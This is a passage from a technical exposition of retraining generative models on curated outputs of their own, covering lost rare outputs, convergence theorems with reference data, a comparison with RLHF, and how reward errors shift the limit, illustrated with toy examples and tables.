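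In practice, confidence also varies within each class, and selection favours the clearest examples of both. If the initial model produced trucks and cats equally often, and the top set contained 90 per cent of the trucks but only 45 per cent of the cats, the final model would produce twice as many trucks as cats. A reward can therefore create a bias through any feature that correlates with it.

The usual quality measures gave conflicting results. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, rose sharply in both runs, indicating a worse match. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, improved. Ferbach and colleagues attribute most of the increase in FID to the unequal class shares rather than to worse individual images. Someone judging the images one at a time could therefore see an improvement even as whole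 classes became rare.

Three independent runs with the confidence reward gave similar curves. The airplane result comes from a single run, because 20 rounds took about 22 hours on one high-end graphics processor. These experiments are good evidence that, on small images, retraining moves the model in the predicted direction even when training is imperfect. They cannot test whether people choose according to the Luce rule, because the choices were made by a program written to follow it.

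### How rare outputs disappear

The exact loop can promote an output that starts with a probability of one in a billion, but a finite loop can promote it only if the model draws it. If the curator makes N choices per round, each from a pool of K candidates, the model draws NK candidates per round. An output of probability p is missing from all of them with probability (1 − p)^(NK).

| Probability of the output | 10,000 draws | 50,000 draws | 1,000,000 draws |
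|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 61% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.995% | 99.9% |

The first two columns correspond to the numbers of candidates in the toy and CIFAR-10 experiments. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, uses the same formula for words missing from a batch of generated text. If the next model trains only on that batch and only reproduces the frequencies it observes, a missing word is permanently lost.

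In the earlier example, picture E starts with a probability of one in a billion, and the exact loop converges to it. With 50,000 draws, E would have a 0.005 per cent chance of appearing in the first round, so the finite loop would almost certainly lose it immediately and end at "always C".

An output must also be picked to enter the training set. Each choice selects x with probability p H(x), where H is the curation weight, so x is missing from a training set of N outputs with probability (1 − p H(x))^N. With the CIFAR-10 numbers, an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a weight of 2 appears among the 50,000 candidates in 99 per cent of rounds, but is absent from 61 per cent of the training sets of 2,500. Keeping only a small share of the candidates therefore raises the chance of losing outputs that the curator likes.

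Even an output that reaches the training set is not yet safe. If it occurs there once, the next model gives it a probability of 1/N, and the number of copies in the next training set is approximately Poisson distributed with mean H. While the output stays rare and H stays constant, its chance s of escaping early extinction satisfies

s = 1 − exp(−H s).

For H = 2 this gives 80 per cent, but for H = 1.1 it gives only 18 per cent. An output with a small advantage usually disappears by chance before selection can make it common. A finite loop therefore tends to end at the best output that survived the early rounds, which may be worse than the best output the initial model could produce.

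Finite samples also break ties. In the exact loop, two equally liked pictures keep their relative proportions forever. With N picks, each round copies the proportions of a random sample instead, so they change by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) uses the standard result that the chance of two independent draws differing shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/N per round. This chance takes about 1,700 rounds to halve with 2,500 picks, but only 69 with 100 picks. Eventually only one of the tied pictures remains. Each picture's chance of being the one that remains equals its initial share among them, so the exact limit is correct as an average over many runs but not as the outcome of any single run.

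*First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes (2025)* tested a formula for when the first rare state would vanish in a loop without selection. The test retrained a model of a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one, with 100,000 samples per round. Over 100 repetitions, the first state disappeared after an average of about 311 rounds, and the distribution of these times agreed with the formula. If the loop runs long enough, even a large sample only delays such losses.

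Chance can also stop improvement that would otherwise continue. In the earlier example with a standard normal start and the reward r(x) = x, the exact large-pool loop raises the mean by 1 every round forever. Suppose a new normal distribution is fitted to n picks in each round. The fitted variance then shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n. Since each round raises the mean by the current variance, the expected total rise is

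1 + (1 − 1/n) + (1 − 1/n)² + … = n.

With 100 picks per round, the mean would therefore rise by only 100 on average before the loop ran out of variation.

Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR (2026)* considers language models that learn from groups of their own answers. A solution type with probability 0.1 per cent appears in only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 answers, and the expected training signal for it also shrinks with its probability. Replaying stored examples removes the need to rediscover the solution.

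### Networks that generalise

These losses are permanent only if each model copies the frequencies in its training set. A neural network can produce outputs that were not in its training set, so an output missing from one round may return later, and the loop may move beyond the top set in the theorem.

Gilestro measured such departures by retraining several kinds of network on their own outputs without selection. Two networks that generate sequences spread probability onto unseen items. They lost variety more slowly than exact resampling, but kept producing spurious items. An image autoencoder, which compresses pictures and reconstructs them, instead concentrated on its most common outputs. Trained on handwritten digits in three stroke thicknesses, it went from producing thirty kinds of digit to one within fifteen rounds. Generalisation can therefore help preserve rare outputs or speed up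 their loss, depending on the network.

Spreading probability also keeps the loop from reaching its exact limit. Suppose that in every large-pool round the toy model moved 1 per cent of its probability from the selected distribution to A, B and C in equal parts. C's share would settle at 98.9 per cent instead of 100, because retraining would keep restoring some of the probability that selection took from A and B.

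### Models that cannot represent the picks

A limited model family introduces errors that more data cannot remove. In the earlier example with two independent features, these errors made the loop lose its best outputs. They can also prevent the loop from improving at all.

For example, a model might produce red or blue squares and circles but have to choose colour and shape independently. The curator likes red squares and blue circles (exp r = 4) and dislikes the other two combinations (exp r = 1). If all four start out equally likely, the mean of exp r is 2.5. Selection from a large pool makes 80 per cent of the picks red squares or blue circles, which raises their mean to 3.4. But half of the picks are still red and half are still square, so the independent model that fits them best is the one from before the round. Retraining undoes the whole gain, and the loop stays at a mixture of two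 reward levels, which could not be a fixed point if retraining were exact.

This balance is unstable. If a random sample contains slightly more red and more squares than expected, red squares become more common, and selection increases both features further. The loop eventually produces only red squares, or only blue circles if the sample happens to favor blue and circles instead. An exact loop would keep both combinations at equal shares.

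Riis illustrates the effect of a short memory with a model that predicts each word from the previous two, fitted to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. Five independent loops each ran for ten rounds and generated 120,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per round. Without selection, rare two-word contexts vanished, so the model fell back on shorter ones and its prose became more generic. A filter that favoured words from which the text could continue for several more steps preserved usable contexts for longer but made the text more repetitive.

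### What the finite-sample theorems establish

Several recent theorems cover retraining on a finite number of samples instead of exact retraining, but they also simplify the model or change the selection rule. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies linear regression, which models a number y as a weighted sum of inputs plus noise. The current model generates values of y, a verifier accepts those close enough to its own prediction, and a new regression is fitted to the accepted data.

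Let θₖ be the list of weights after k rounds and θ_c the list at the centre of the verifier's knowledge. With d weights, noise variance σ² and nⱼ accepted samples per input direction in round j, their bound on the expected squared distance is

E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + dσ² × (sum over j from 0 to k − 1 of ρ^(2(k−j)−1)/nⱼ),

for some constant ρ between 0 and 1. The first term shows the influence of the initial model fading at a geometric rate. The second adds up the sampling errors, with recent ones counting most. If every round has the same number n of accepted samples, the second term never exceeds dσ²ρ/(n(1 − ρ²)). For d = 8, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.8, that is 0.18 with 100 samples and 0.018 with 1,000. The bound goes to zero only if the sample size keeps growing.

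In the regression, the new model adds fresh noise around its predictions, so some of its outputs again fall outside the accepted range. Filtering them out moves the model closer to the verifier's centre. If the new model instead copied the accepted data exactly, all its outputs would pass the same filter, and the loop would stop changing after one round. The limit is a regression with the verifier's weights and the usual noise, rather than a distribution with a single reward level.

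Without a verifier, increasing the sample size can limit the accumulated error but does not move the model towards a better one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse (2025)* likewise finds that, without selection, increasing the sample size fast enough prevents collapse in a broad class of parametric models, and that large estimation bias speeds up collapse.

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, drop the assumption that inputs lie along fixed directions, and examine how strict the verifier should be. The verifier accepts an answer if its error is at most δ, while the model adds noise of size s to its answers. When training updates all weights, the part of the expected error inherited from the old model is of order

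(d/n) min(1, (δ/s)⁴),

where n is now the number of real examples behind the initial model. Once δ is below s, halving it reduces this part by a factor of about 16, provided that enough answers still pass.

This improvement requires some noise. Without it, the model would repeat its old predictions, and the verifier could only select inputs on which they were already nearly right. Too much noise increases the remaining error, so an intermediate amount can work best. When training updates only some of the weights, an overly strict verifier can also increase the error by leaving too few samples. For repeated rounds that update all weights, Sheen and Zhou prove that the initial error shrinks geometrically if δ is small enough relative to the noise, and that it cannot shrink quickly if δ is large.

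Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study language models that curate their own outputs. The reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current model gives it, and each update solves a KL-regularised objective anchored to that model. They prove that with n samples per round, the error falls roughly as 1/√n, and the influence of the initial model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. The theorem assumes that the model family contains the optimal solution, and that the most likely answer keeps a minimum probability and a clear margin over the other answers.

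A single round fails if the updated model gives its most likely answer a probability of at most one half, which can happen when the initial model spreads its probability over too many answers. If the initial model is nearly uniform over M answers, n must be well above M for one update to succeed reliably, even in principle. Success does not require the most likely answer to be good. With a KL coefficient of 1, an exact update squares every probability and renormalizes. This would take the toy model from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.78, 0.20, 0.02), and repeated updates would lead it to always produce A, the picture that the human curator likes least.

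These theorems show that selection can overcome sampling error in particular settings, usually with enough data and a suitable model family. None of them proves convergence to the top set for a finite-sample loop with Luce selection and a general neural network.

### Other image and language tests

Yi and colleagues tested their predictions on an image generator that started with 500 real handwritten digits. In each round, a classifier trained to tell real digits from generated ones kept the most realistic 10 per cent of images for each digit. After 40 rounds, the best model had an FID of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. Loops without selection degraded severely. Quality eventually stopped improving, partly because the classifier rejected too many of the forms that were hard to generate. These results support both the predicted improvement under selection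 and the concern about losing rare outputs.

Their language test used a small model, SmolLM2-135M, to write one-sentence summaries of news articles. In every round they kept the 12.5 per cent of summaries that shared the most words with human-written references. Over 15 rounds, the score on new articles rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without selection, it stayed near its initial value.

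This experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem than it may appear. The model always chose the most likely next token, so it wrote only one summary per article. Selection could therefore only determine which articles entered the training set, not which summary of each to keep. If retraining had been exact for each prompt, no summary would have changed. The improvement must have come from the network applying what it learned from some articles to others, an effect the theorem leaves out.

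*Break Step (2026)* measured diversity in larger language models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round, the model generated continuations of 4,200 prompts, a quality filter kept 2,100, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on them. Vocabulary became less varied at very different speeds depending on the model. The rapid losses came from reusing the same random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random choices) in every round, not from repeated training alone. Reusing the seed violates the assumption of independent draws and can push the model in the same direction each time. Attributing a fall in diversity to the curator would require a new seed each round and a comparison loop that keeps the same number of outputs at random.

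## What changes when reference data is mixed back in

The loops with selection described so far trained each new model only on the curator's picks. Ferbach and colleagues expect that datasets collected from the web will keep containing real data as well. They therefore also analyse a loop in which a fixed reference distribution, p_ref, supplies a share α of every training set. With exact retraining, the next model is the corresponding mixture:

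pₜ₊₁(x) = α p_ref(x) + (1 − α) pₜ(x) H(x).

The reference can be real data or the output of the initial model. In the original notation, λ is the number of curated examples for each reference example, so α = 1/(1 + λ).

The table follows the toy model with α = 1/2, very large pools and the initial model as the reference.

| Round | A | B | C | Mean exp r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.600 |
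| 1 | 0.488 | 0.338 | 0.175 | 1.863 |
| 2 | 0.431 | 0.331 | 0.238 | 2.045 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.312 | 0.283 | 2.160 |
| 5 | 0.388 | 0.282 | 0.330 | 2.271 |
| 10 | 0.382 | 0.264 | 0.353 | 2.324 |
| Limit | 0.382 | 0.263 | 0.355 | 2.328 |

In the first round, selection alone would give (0.375, 0.375, 0.25), and the reference data moves the model halfway back to its starting distribution. Over later rounds, C's share levels off at 35.5 per cent instead of approaching 100. "Always C" is no longer a fixed point, because one round would turn it into (0.3, 0.15, 0.55).

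The variance of the reward also stays above zero. At the limit, the variance of exp r is 1.69, about twice its initial value. Selection still raises the mean of exp r from 2.328 to 3.056 in every round, and mixing in the reference data brings it back to 2.328.

### No output can disappear

The curated part of the mixture is never negative, so from the first round on, pₜ(x) is at least α p_ref(x). In the example, A's share can never fall below 30 per cent, however much the curator dislikes it. The ratio p_ref(x)/pₜ(x) is therefore at most 1/α, and averaging its logarithm gives

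KL(p_ref||pₜ) ≤ log(1/α).

This bound holds for every pool size and every reward. For α = 1/2, the bound is 0.69 and the divergence at the limit is 0.18. The total variation distance from the reference is at most 1 − α, because only the curated part of the mixture can differ from the reference.

The reference data can also restore outputs that a finite loop has lost by chance. If each round uses fresh reference samples, a missing image eventually reappears in the training data. A fixed reference collection can restore only the images it contains.

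### Selection still raises the average reward

Let Dₜ be the amount by which the model's mean exp r exceeds that of the reference, and let gₜ be the gain from selection in that round. Mixing shrinks both by the same factor:

Dₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)(Dₜ + gₜ).

If the loop starts at the reference, D₀ is zero. Since gₜ is never negative, the mean never falls below its starting level.

A positive lower bound requires the rewards to stay spread out. Two independent draws from the model both come from the reference part with probability α², so the variance of exp r is at least α² times its variance under the reference. Combining this with Lemma 2.2, the earlier bound on the gain from one round, Ferbach and colleagues obtain Theorem 2.3. For every round after the start,

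Dₜ ≥ α²(1 − α) · ((K − 1)/K) · Var_ref(exp r) / exp r*.

They also show that in the long run D is at least 1/α times this amount. For very large pools, *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* improves the long-run bound by another factor of 1/α. The variance of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the variances of its parts, so α² can be replaced with α.

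All three bounds are loose. In the example with α = 1/2 and very large pools, one guarantees a rise of 0.026 in every round, and the other two guarantee long-run rises of 0.053 and 0.105. The actual long-run rise is 0.728. The bound in Theorem 2.3 does not show how much reference data to use, because it is largest at α = 2/3 and vanishes as α approaches zero, while the actual gain keeps growing as the reference share falls.

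This guarantee depends on the starting point, because adding reference data can make a model worse if its outputs are already better than the reference. For example, a model that always draws C has a mean of 4, which would fall to 2.328 under the same conditions.

### How common an output can become

The lower limit α p_ref(x) keeps outputs from disappearing but does not stop rare ones from taking over much of the output. Theorem 2.4 of Ferbach and colleagues addresses this. If the initial model is the reference and λ is below 1/(K − 1), then in every round

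KL(pₜ||p_ref) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1)).

The condition on λ means that the curated share, 1 − α, must be below 1/K.

The proof follows the largest value of pₜ(x)/p_ref(x), which starts at 1. Call it Mₜ. The curation weight never exceeds K, so dividing the update by p_ref(x) gives

Mₜ₊₁ ≤ α + (1 − α) K Mₜ.

When the curated share is below 1/K, the equation M = α + (1 − α) K M has the positive solution

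M = α / (1 − (1 − α)K) = 1 / (1 − λ(K − 1)).

This M is at least 1. If Mₜ is at most M, the inequality implies that Mₜ₊₁ is too, so no output ever becomes more than M times as probable as in the reference. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this probability ratio, so it cannot exceed log M.

With pools of four, a curated share of 10 per cent gives M = 1.5 and a KL bound of 0.41. At 20 per cent, M is 4 and the bound is 1.39. As the share approaches 25 per cent, the bound goes to infinity.

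A very rare favourite can start to spread when the curated share of the training data, 1 − α, exceeds 1/K, where K is the pool size. Suppose the reference hardly ever produces a certain picture, but the curator picks it whenever it appears. While the picture is rare, selection multiplies its probability by almost K, and mixing multiplies the result by 1 − α. With pools of four and a curated share of 20 per cent, the product is about 0.8, so the picture stays rare. With a curated share of 50 per cent, the product is about 2, and the picture spreads until it makes up about 46 per cent of the output, however rare it is in the reference. Above the threshold, therefore, no single limit on KL(pₜ||p_ref) holds for every reward and every reference.

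### A unique limit when the curated share is small

Theorem 2.4 bounds how far the model moves but does not establish whether it converges. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* proves that the model converges under the same condition, which in terms of the reference share is α > (K − 1)/K.

The proof compares two models at total variation distance d. One can pair their draws so that the two outputs agree with probability 1 − d. Two paired pools of K candidates then agree in every place with probability at least 1 − Kd, and identical pools can lead to identical picks. After selection, the models are therefore at most Kd apart. Mixing both with the same reference data multiplies this distance by 1 − α, so the distance after a full round is at most ρd, where

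ρ = K(1 − α).

If ρ is below 1, every round brings any two models closer together. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, there is then exactly one fixed point p*, and the loop approaches it from any start:

d_TV(pₜ, p*) ≤ ρᵗ d_TV(p₀, p*).

With pools of four and α = 0.8, ρ is 0.8, so after 20 rounds at most 1.2 per cent of the initial distance remains. The same contraction limits the effect of small errors in the reward.

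Unlike the limit of the loop without reference data, this limit does not depend on the initial model. If the curator likes C and D equally, their relative proportions end up matching those in the reference data, whatever they were at the start. The reference data can also introduce outputs that the initial model could not produce.

The theorem applies even when the reward has no upper limit. In the earlier example with a standard normal start and the reward r(x) = x, the large-pool loop without reference data moved to the right forever. With pools of four and a standard normal reference supplying more than 75 per cent of the data, the loop converges. With very large pools and α = 1/2, it would not converge, because about half of the output would keep moving to the right while the rest stayed near the reference. The theorem also allows noisy raters, as long as the noise has the same distribution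 for every output.

The share of reference data must exceed 50 per cent for pairs, 75 per cent for pools of four and 95 per cent for pools of 20. As the pool size K goes to infinity, this condition allows no curated data, so the large-pool limit needs a different proof.

### The explicit limit for large pools

In the large-pool limit, H(x) is Q(x) divided by its average under the current model, where Q is the average utility. Without noise in the ratings, Q is simply exp r. Let c be the average of Q under the fixed point p*. Setting pₜ₊₁ and pₜ both equal to p* gives

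p*(x) = α p_ref(x) + (1 − α) p*(x) Q(x)/c,

and solving for p*(x) gives

p*(x) = α p_ref(x) / (1 − (1 − α) Q(x)/c).

One finds c by requiring the probabilities to sum to one. For the toy model with α = 1/2, the equation is

0.3/(1 − 0.5/c) + 0.15/(1 − 1/c) + 0.05/(1 − 2/c) = 1,

and its solution is c ≈ 2.328. Substituting this value gives the limit (0.382, 0.263, 0.355). The next table gives the limits for other reference shares.

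| Reference share α | A | B | C | Mean exp r (= c) | KL(p_ref‖p*) | Its bound, log(1/α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.575 | 0.307 | 0.119 | 1.66 | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.522 | 0.311 | 0.167 | 1.81 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.382 | 0.263 | 0.355 | 2.33 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.658 | 3.12 | 0.70 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.861 | 3.64 | 1.48 | 2.30 |

Even with 10 per cent reference data, about one picture in seven is A or B. A remains more common than B because it is twice as common in the reference data, although the curator prefers B.

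For the formula to give positive probabilities, c must be greater than (1 − α)Q*, where Q* is the highest average utility. As c falls towards that value, the probabilities in the formula grow, and their sum must exceed one before c gets there. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* expresses this condition as

α > 1 / E_ref[Q*/(Q* − Q)].

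If the reference gives the top set positive probability, the average on the right is infinite, and any α above zero is enough. The reference always does so when there are finitely many outputs and it can produce all of them.

With continuous outputs, the share of reference data, α, may have to exceed a threshold to keep a fixed point from concentrating probability on a single output. Suppose the reference is uniform on a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions and Q(x) = Q*(1 − |x|²/2), so the curator likes the centre best. The threshold is 1 divided by the average of Q*/(Q* − Q(x)) over the reference. In one or two dimensions, this average is infinite, so any positive α is enough. In three or more, it equals 2d/(d − 2), so α must exceed 1/6 in three dimensions and 0.4 in ten. With a smaller α, any fixed point places some of its probability exactly at the centre. In ten dimensions with α = 0.2,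 half of the output would be there.

The convergence theorem also requires that Q lies between two positive constants, and that the initial model is at most a fixed number of times as likely as the reference to produce any given output. Under these and mild integrability conditions, the loop converges to p*.

### Why the proof uses another distance

Total variation distance is poorly suited to the large-pool proof because two models can move farther apart before they converge. Suppose there are only two pictures, A and C, which the reference produces with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. One model draws C with probability 0.01 and another with probability 0.02, so their total variation distance is 0.01. After a large-pool round with α = 1/2, their probabilities of drawing C are about 0.069 and 0.088, and the distance has grown to about 0.018.

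The Hilbert projective metric compares ratios of probabilities instead:

d_H(u, v) = log(max u(x)/v(x) × max v(x)/u(x)).

In the same example it falls from 0.70 to 0.25. The metric suits this update because rescaling u or v leaves it unchanged. Let w = p/p_ref, and let ⟨w, Q⟩ be the average of wQ under the reference. The update is then

wₜ₊₁(x) = α + (1 − α) Q(x) wₜ(x) / ⟨wₜ, Q⟩.

Multiplying the right-hand side by ⟨wₜ, Q⟩ gives α⟨wₜ, Q⟩ + (1 − α)Q(x)wₜ(x), which is linear in wₜ. A large-pool round is therefore a positive linear map followed by rescaling. By a theorem of Birkhoff, positive linear maps never increase the Hilbert distance, and the paper shows that here the distance to the fixed point shrinks to zero. This implies convergence in total variation and KL divergence.

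The theorem gives no convergence rate, but for a finite list of outputs one can calculate the rate from the linear map. The map's largest eigenvalue is c, and the ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue to c determines how quickly the error shrinks. In the toy model with α = 1/2, the two eigenvalues are 2.33 and 1.32, so each late round leaves about 57 per cent of the previous round's error.

The complete set of results covers four regimes:

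| Pools | Reference data | Limit | Main condition | Form of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | None | Initial model restricted to the top set | Top set has positive initial probability | KL divergence |
| Very large | None | The same, with the top set defined by Q | The same | KL divergence |
| Finite | Share α | Unique fixed point, without a formula | α > (K − 1)/K | Total variation, geometric |
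| Very large | Share α | α p_ref/(1 − (1 − α)Q/c) | α > 1/E_ref[Q*/(Q* − Q)] | Hilbert metric |

### Finite pools with less reference data

The paper does not establish whether the model converges for finite pools when the reference share is (K − 1)/K or less. It also notes that the condition becomes stricter as K grows, even though almost any α is enough in the large-pool limit. This suggests that the threshold comes at least partly from the method of proof.

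Wei and colleagues provide a condition that does not depend on K. Let R again be the ratio of the largest exp r to the smallest. For a fixed reward, their result guarantees a unique limit and geometric convergence if the curated share is below

1 / (2R(2 + R)).

This is always less than 1/6, so for pools of up to six the earlier condition allows more curated data. The new condition allows more only when pools are large and rewards are nearly equal. For the toy model, R is 4 and the curated share must be below 1/48, which is a looser limit than 1/K only for pools of more than 48. At the sharpness τ = 5 that Wei and colleagues use in their experiments, the permitted share is about one in a billion.

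With only two reward levels, the loop provably converges for every K and every α above zero. Suppose the curator prefers C to A. Each additional C in a pool raises the chance that the curator picks a C by less than the previous one did, so C's share after selection is an increasing, concave function of its share before. Mixing in reference data that contains both pictures keeps that shape, and also makes the new share positive when the old one is 0 and less than 1 when the old one is 1. Such a curve crosses the line "new share = old share" exactly once, and C's share moves towards that crossing from either side. Any example in which the loop fails to converge with noiseless ratings must therefore have at least three reward levels.

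The toy model has three outcomes. With pairs and α = 1/2, it lies exactly on the threshold, so the theorem does not apply. A round-by-round calculation from the reference still settles at about (0.494, 0.336, 0.169), with a mean exp r of 1.84.

### An objective with the KL divergence reversed

Ferbach and colleagues see an important connection between their two theorems and RLHF: the reward rises while the model stays near its reference. For large pools, the explicit limit makes a more precise comparison possible. Consider the objective

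E_p[Q] − b KL(p_ref||p), with b = αc/(1 − α).

The KL term equals a constant minus the average of log p(x) under the reference. With a Lagrange multiplier ν that keeps the probabilities summing to one, the condition for a maximum is

Q(x) + b p_ref(x)/p(x) = ν, and so p(x) = b p_ref(x) / (ν − Q(x)).

Multiplying the top and bottom of the explicit fixed point by c/(1 − α) gives this expression, with ν = c/(1 − α). The objective is strictly concave in p wherever p_ref is positive, so the fixed point is its only maximum. For the toy model with α = 1/2, b is 2.33 and ν is 4.66.

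The penalty has this form because the loop trains by maximum likelihood, and maximising likelihood on reference data is the same as minimising KL(p_ref||p). RLHF instead penalises KL(p||p_ref), and it maximises the average of r rather than of exp r. "Reward minus a KL penalty" therefore describes both methods, but they solve different problems. The coefficient b also depends on c, which is known only once the limit has been found, whereas an RLHF developer chooses β in advance.

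RLHF and the retraining loop with reference data can give the favourite the same share and still divide the rest differently. With β = 2/3, RLHF gives the toy model probabilities of (0.267, 0.377, 0.356) for A, B and C. The share of C is almost the same as in the loop with half reference data, but RLHF makes B more common than A, while the loop keeps A more common than B.

The difference is greatest for a rare output with a very high reward. Suppose the reference also produces picture E, with exp r = 100, once in a billion draws. RLHF with β = 2/3 would raise its probability only to about one in two million. The large-pool loop with half reference data would raise it to 45 per cent by the seventh round and 49 per cent in the limit. The loop's penalty for this change is small because KL(p_ref||p) averages over what the reference produces, and the reference almost never produces E. At the limit,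 KL(p_ref||p*) is 0.68, while KL(p*||p_ref) is about 9.5.

The loop penalizes a model that never draws A more heavily than RLHF does. The loop's penalty, KL(p_ref||p), is infinite for such a model, so no finite reward can make up for losing A, while the RLHF penalty is finite.

This derivation does not carry over to finite pools, where H is no longer proportional to Q.

### Experiments with mixed data

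Ferbach and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with λ = 1/2, so that two-thirds of each training set consisted of real images. The reward was again based on the classifier's confidence, but the class shares stayed roughly uniform. The average reward rose and then levelled off. FID changed much less than before, and precision still increased.

The rising reward agrees with Theorem 2.3, which holds for any K. At λ = 1/2, Theorem 2.4 applies only to pairs, since K must be below 3, and it would then limit KL(pₜ||p_ref) to 0.69. Ferbach and colleagues do not state K for this run either. If it was 20, as the numbers of images suggest, ρ would be 6.7, far outside the range of both Theorem 2.4 and the finite-pool convergence theorem.

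For any pool size, exact retraining guarantees only that each class makes up between 6.7 and 40 per cent of the output, because two-thirds of the data has equal class shares and the curator determines the remaining third. The classes in the experiment were probably nearly equal partly because their average confidence differed little. In the earlier illustration, a truck's reward was 0.6 higher than a cat's. If these were the only two classes and were equally common in the reference data, the large-pool loop with two-thirds reference data would settle at 57 per cent trucks and 43 per cent cats.

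In the experiments with points in the plane, the curator picked one point from each pair, and the models were retrained on equal amounts of real and selected data. This puts the experiments exactly on the threshold, where neither theorem applies. The models remained stable and placed more points in the highly rewarded regions. If the curator always picked a point from the rewarded cluster when a pair contained one, that cluster's share would rise to 31 per cent in five rounds and settle at 35 per cent. Without real data, it would reach 99 per cent in five rounds.

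Wei and colleagues ran newer CIFAR-10 retraining loops with several shares of reference data, using a reward that initially favoured airplanes and changed slowly. They report that after 20 rounds, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had a share between 5.9 and 7.7 per cent when half of the data came from a uniform reference, and between 9.7 and 11.3 per cent when 80 per cent did. All of these shares exceed the guaranteed minimums of 5 and 8 per cent, respectively.

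They are also higher than the large-pool formula predicts. If the classifier were always certain and the initial reward stayed fixed, the loop with 80 per cent reference data would settle at 28 per cent airplanes and about 8 per cent for each other class. The difference may arise because the curator chose 5,000 images from only 10,000 candidates. If it could pick each image only once, selection could at most double the share of airplanes in a round. The limit would then be about 13 per cent airplanes and 9.6 per cent for each other class, which is closer to the measured shares.

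## When the reward is wrong or the selection is manipulated

Suppose the reward r(x) measures what people want, but the curator selects according to r(x) + d(x), where d(x) is an error. All the earlier results then apply to r + d. Without reference data, the model converges to the outputs with the highest r + d. The mean of exp(r + d) rises during retraining, but the mean of r may fall.

### How a small error can change the whole limit

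Let e be the size of the largest reward error on any output. Theorem 5.2 of *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* covers loops without reference data, for finite and very large pools. It assumes that the initial model gives positive probability to the top set and to some outputs whose rewards are below r* by at most e. Some reward error of size e then makes the loop converge to only outputs outside the correct top set. The total variation distance between the correct and actual limits is 1, the maximum.

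For example, suppose a model produces picture C half the time and picture D the other half. C has a reward of 1.00 and D has a reward of 0.99. With correct rewards, the loop ends with the model always producing C. For e = 0.01, the error constructed in the proof lowers C's reward by 0.01 and raises D's by 0.01. D then has the higher reward, so the loop ends with the model always producing D. Any e above 0.005 would have the same effect, because the errors on the two pictures add up.

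The paper describes the limit as unstable under arbitrarily small errors, which is true if the model can produce outputs with rewards arbitrarily close to r*. It is not true for C and D alone, because an error below 0.005 leaves C ahead. The limit is more fragile when rewards tie exactly. If a thousand equally likely pictures shared the highest reward, the slightest error could put one of them ahead and move the limit by a total variation distance of 0.999.

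A distance of 1 means that the outputs all differ from those reached under the true reward, but they need not be much worse. Suppose the best output has true reward r* and the wrong reward is off by at most e for any output. An output can then score highest under the wrong reward only if its true reward is at least r* − 2e, because the error can raise its score by at most e and lower the best output's score by at most e. The loop that ends at D loses only 0.01 in true reward.

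### How long an error takes to matter

After t large-pool rounds with the same error, the probability of x is proportional to p₀(x) exp(t r(x) + t d(x)). The error therefore shifts the log-odds between two outputs x and y by t(d(x) − d(y)), which is at most 2et in size. With e = 0.01, the error can change the odds by a factor of at most 1.22 after ten rounds and 7.4 after a hundred. The table shows the example with C and D, where the error reaches this limit.

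| Large-pool rounds | Share of C, correct rewards | Share of C, wrong rewards | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.462 |
| 500 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.987 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Small errors can therefore have a large effect only if the loop runs for many rounds. Running t rounds corresponds to RLHF with β = 1/t, so the same error shifts the log-odds of the RLHF solution by at most 2e/β.

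These limits depend on the largest error, which can be far larger than the typical error. Suppose the toy model with A, B and C also produces a defective picture, F, once in a million draws. F's true exp r is 1, but the curator rates it as 8 and rates everything else correctly. The average error over the initial model's outputs is only 0.000002, so the curator would look almost perfect in a test on ordinary samples. But in the large-pool limit, F's odds against C double every round. The mean of the true exp r climbs from 1.6 to 3.97 after nine rounds, then drops to 2.30 after 17 and 1.26 after 20. The mean of the curator's ratings rises every round.

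A language model's reward can also rise while its accuracy declines. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares GRPO training on clean data with training on data labelled entirely with a model's own wrong answers. The average reward during training was 149 per cent higher with the wrong labels, because the model already tended to give those answers, but the model's accuracy declined.

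### How reference data limits the damage

Reference data removes the instability under the conditions that guarantee convergence. For finite pools, these are a reference share α above (K − 1)/K and, if the ratings are noisy, the same noise distribution for every output. Theorem 5.3 of *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* then limits the total variation distance between the models with and without the error, in every round and in the limit, to

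eρ / (4(1 − ρ)), where ρ = K(1 − α).

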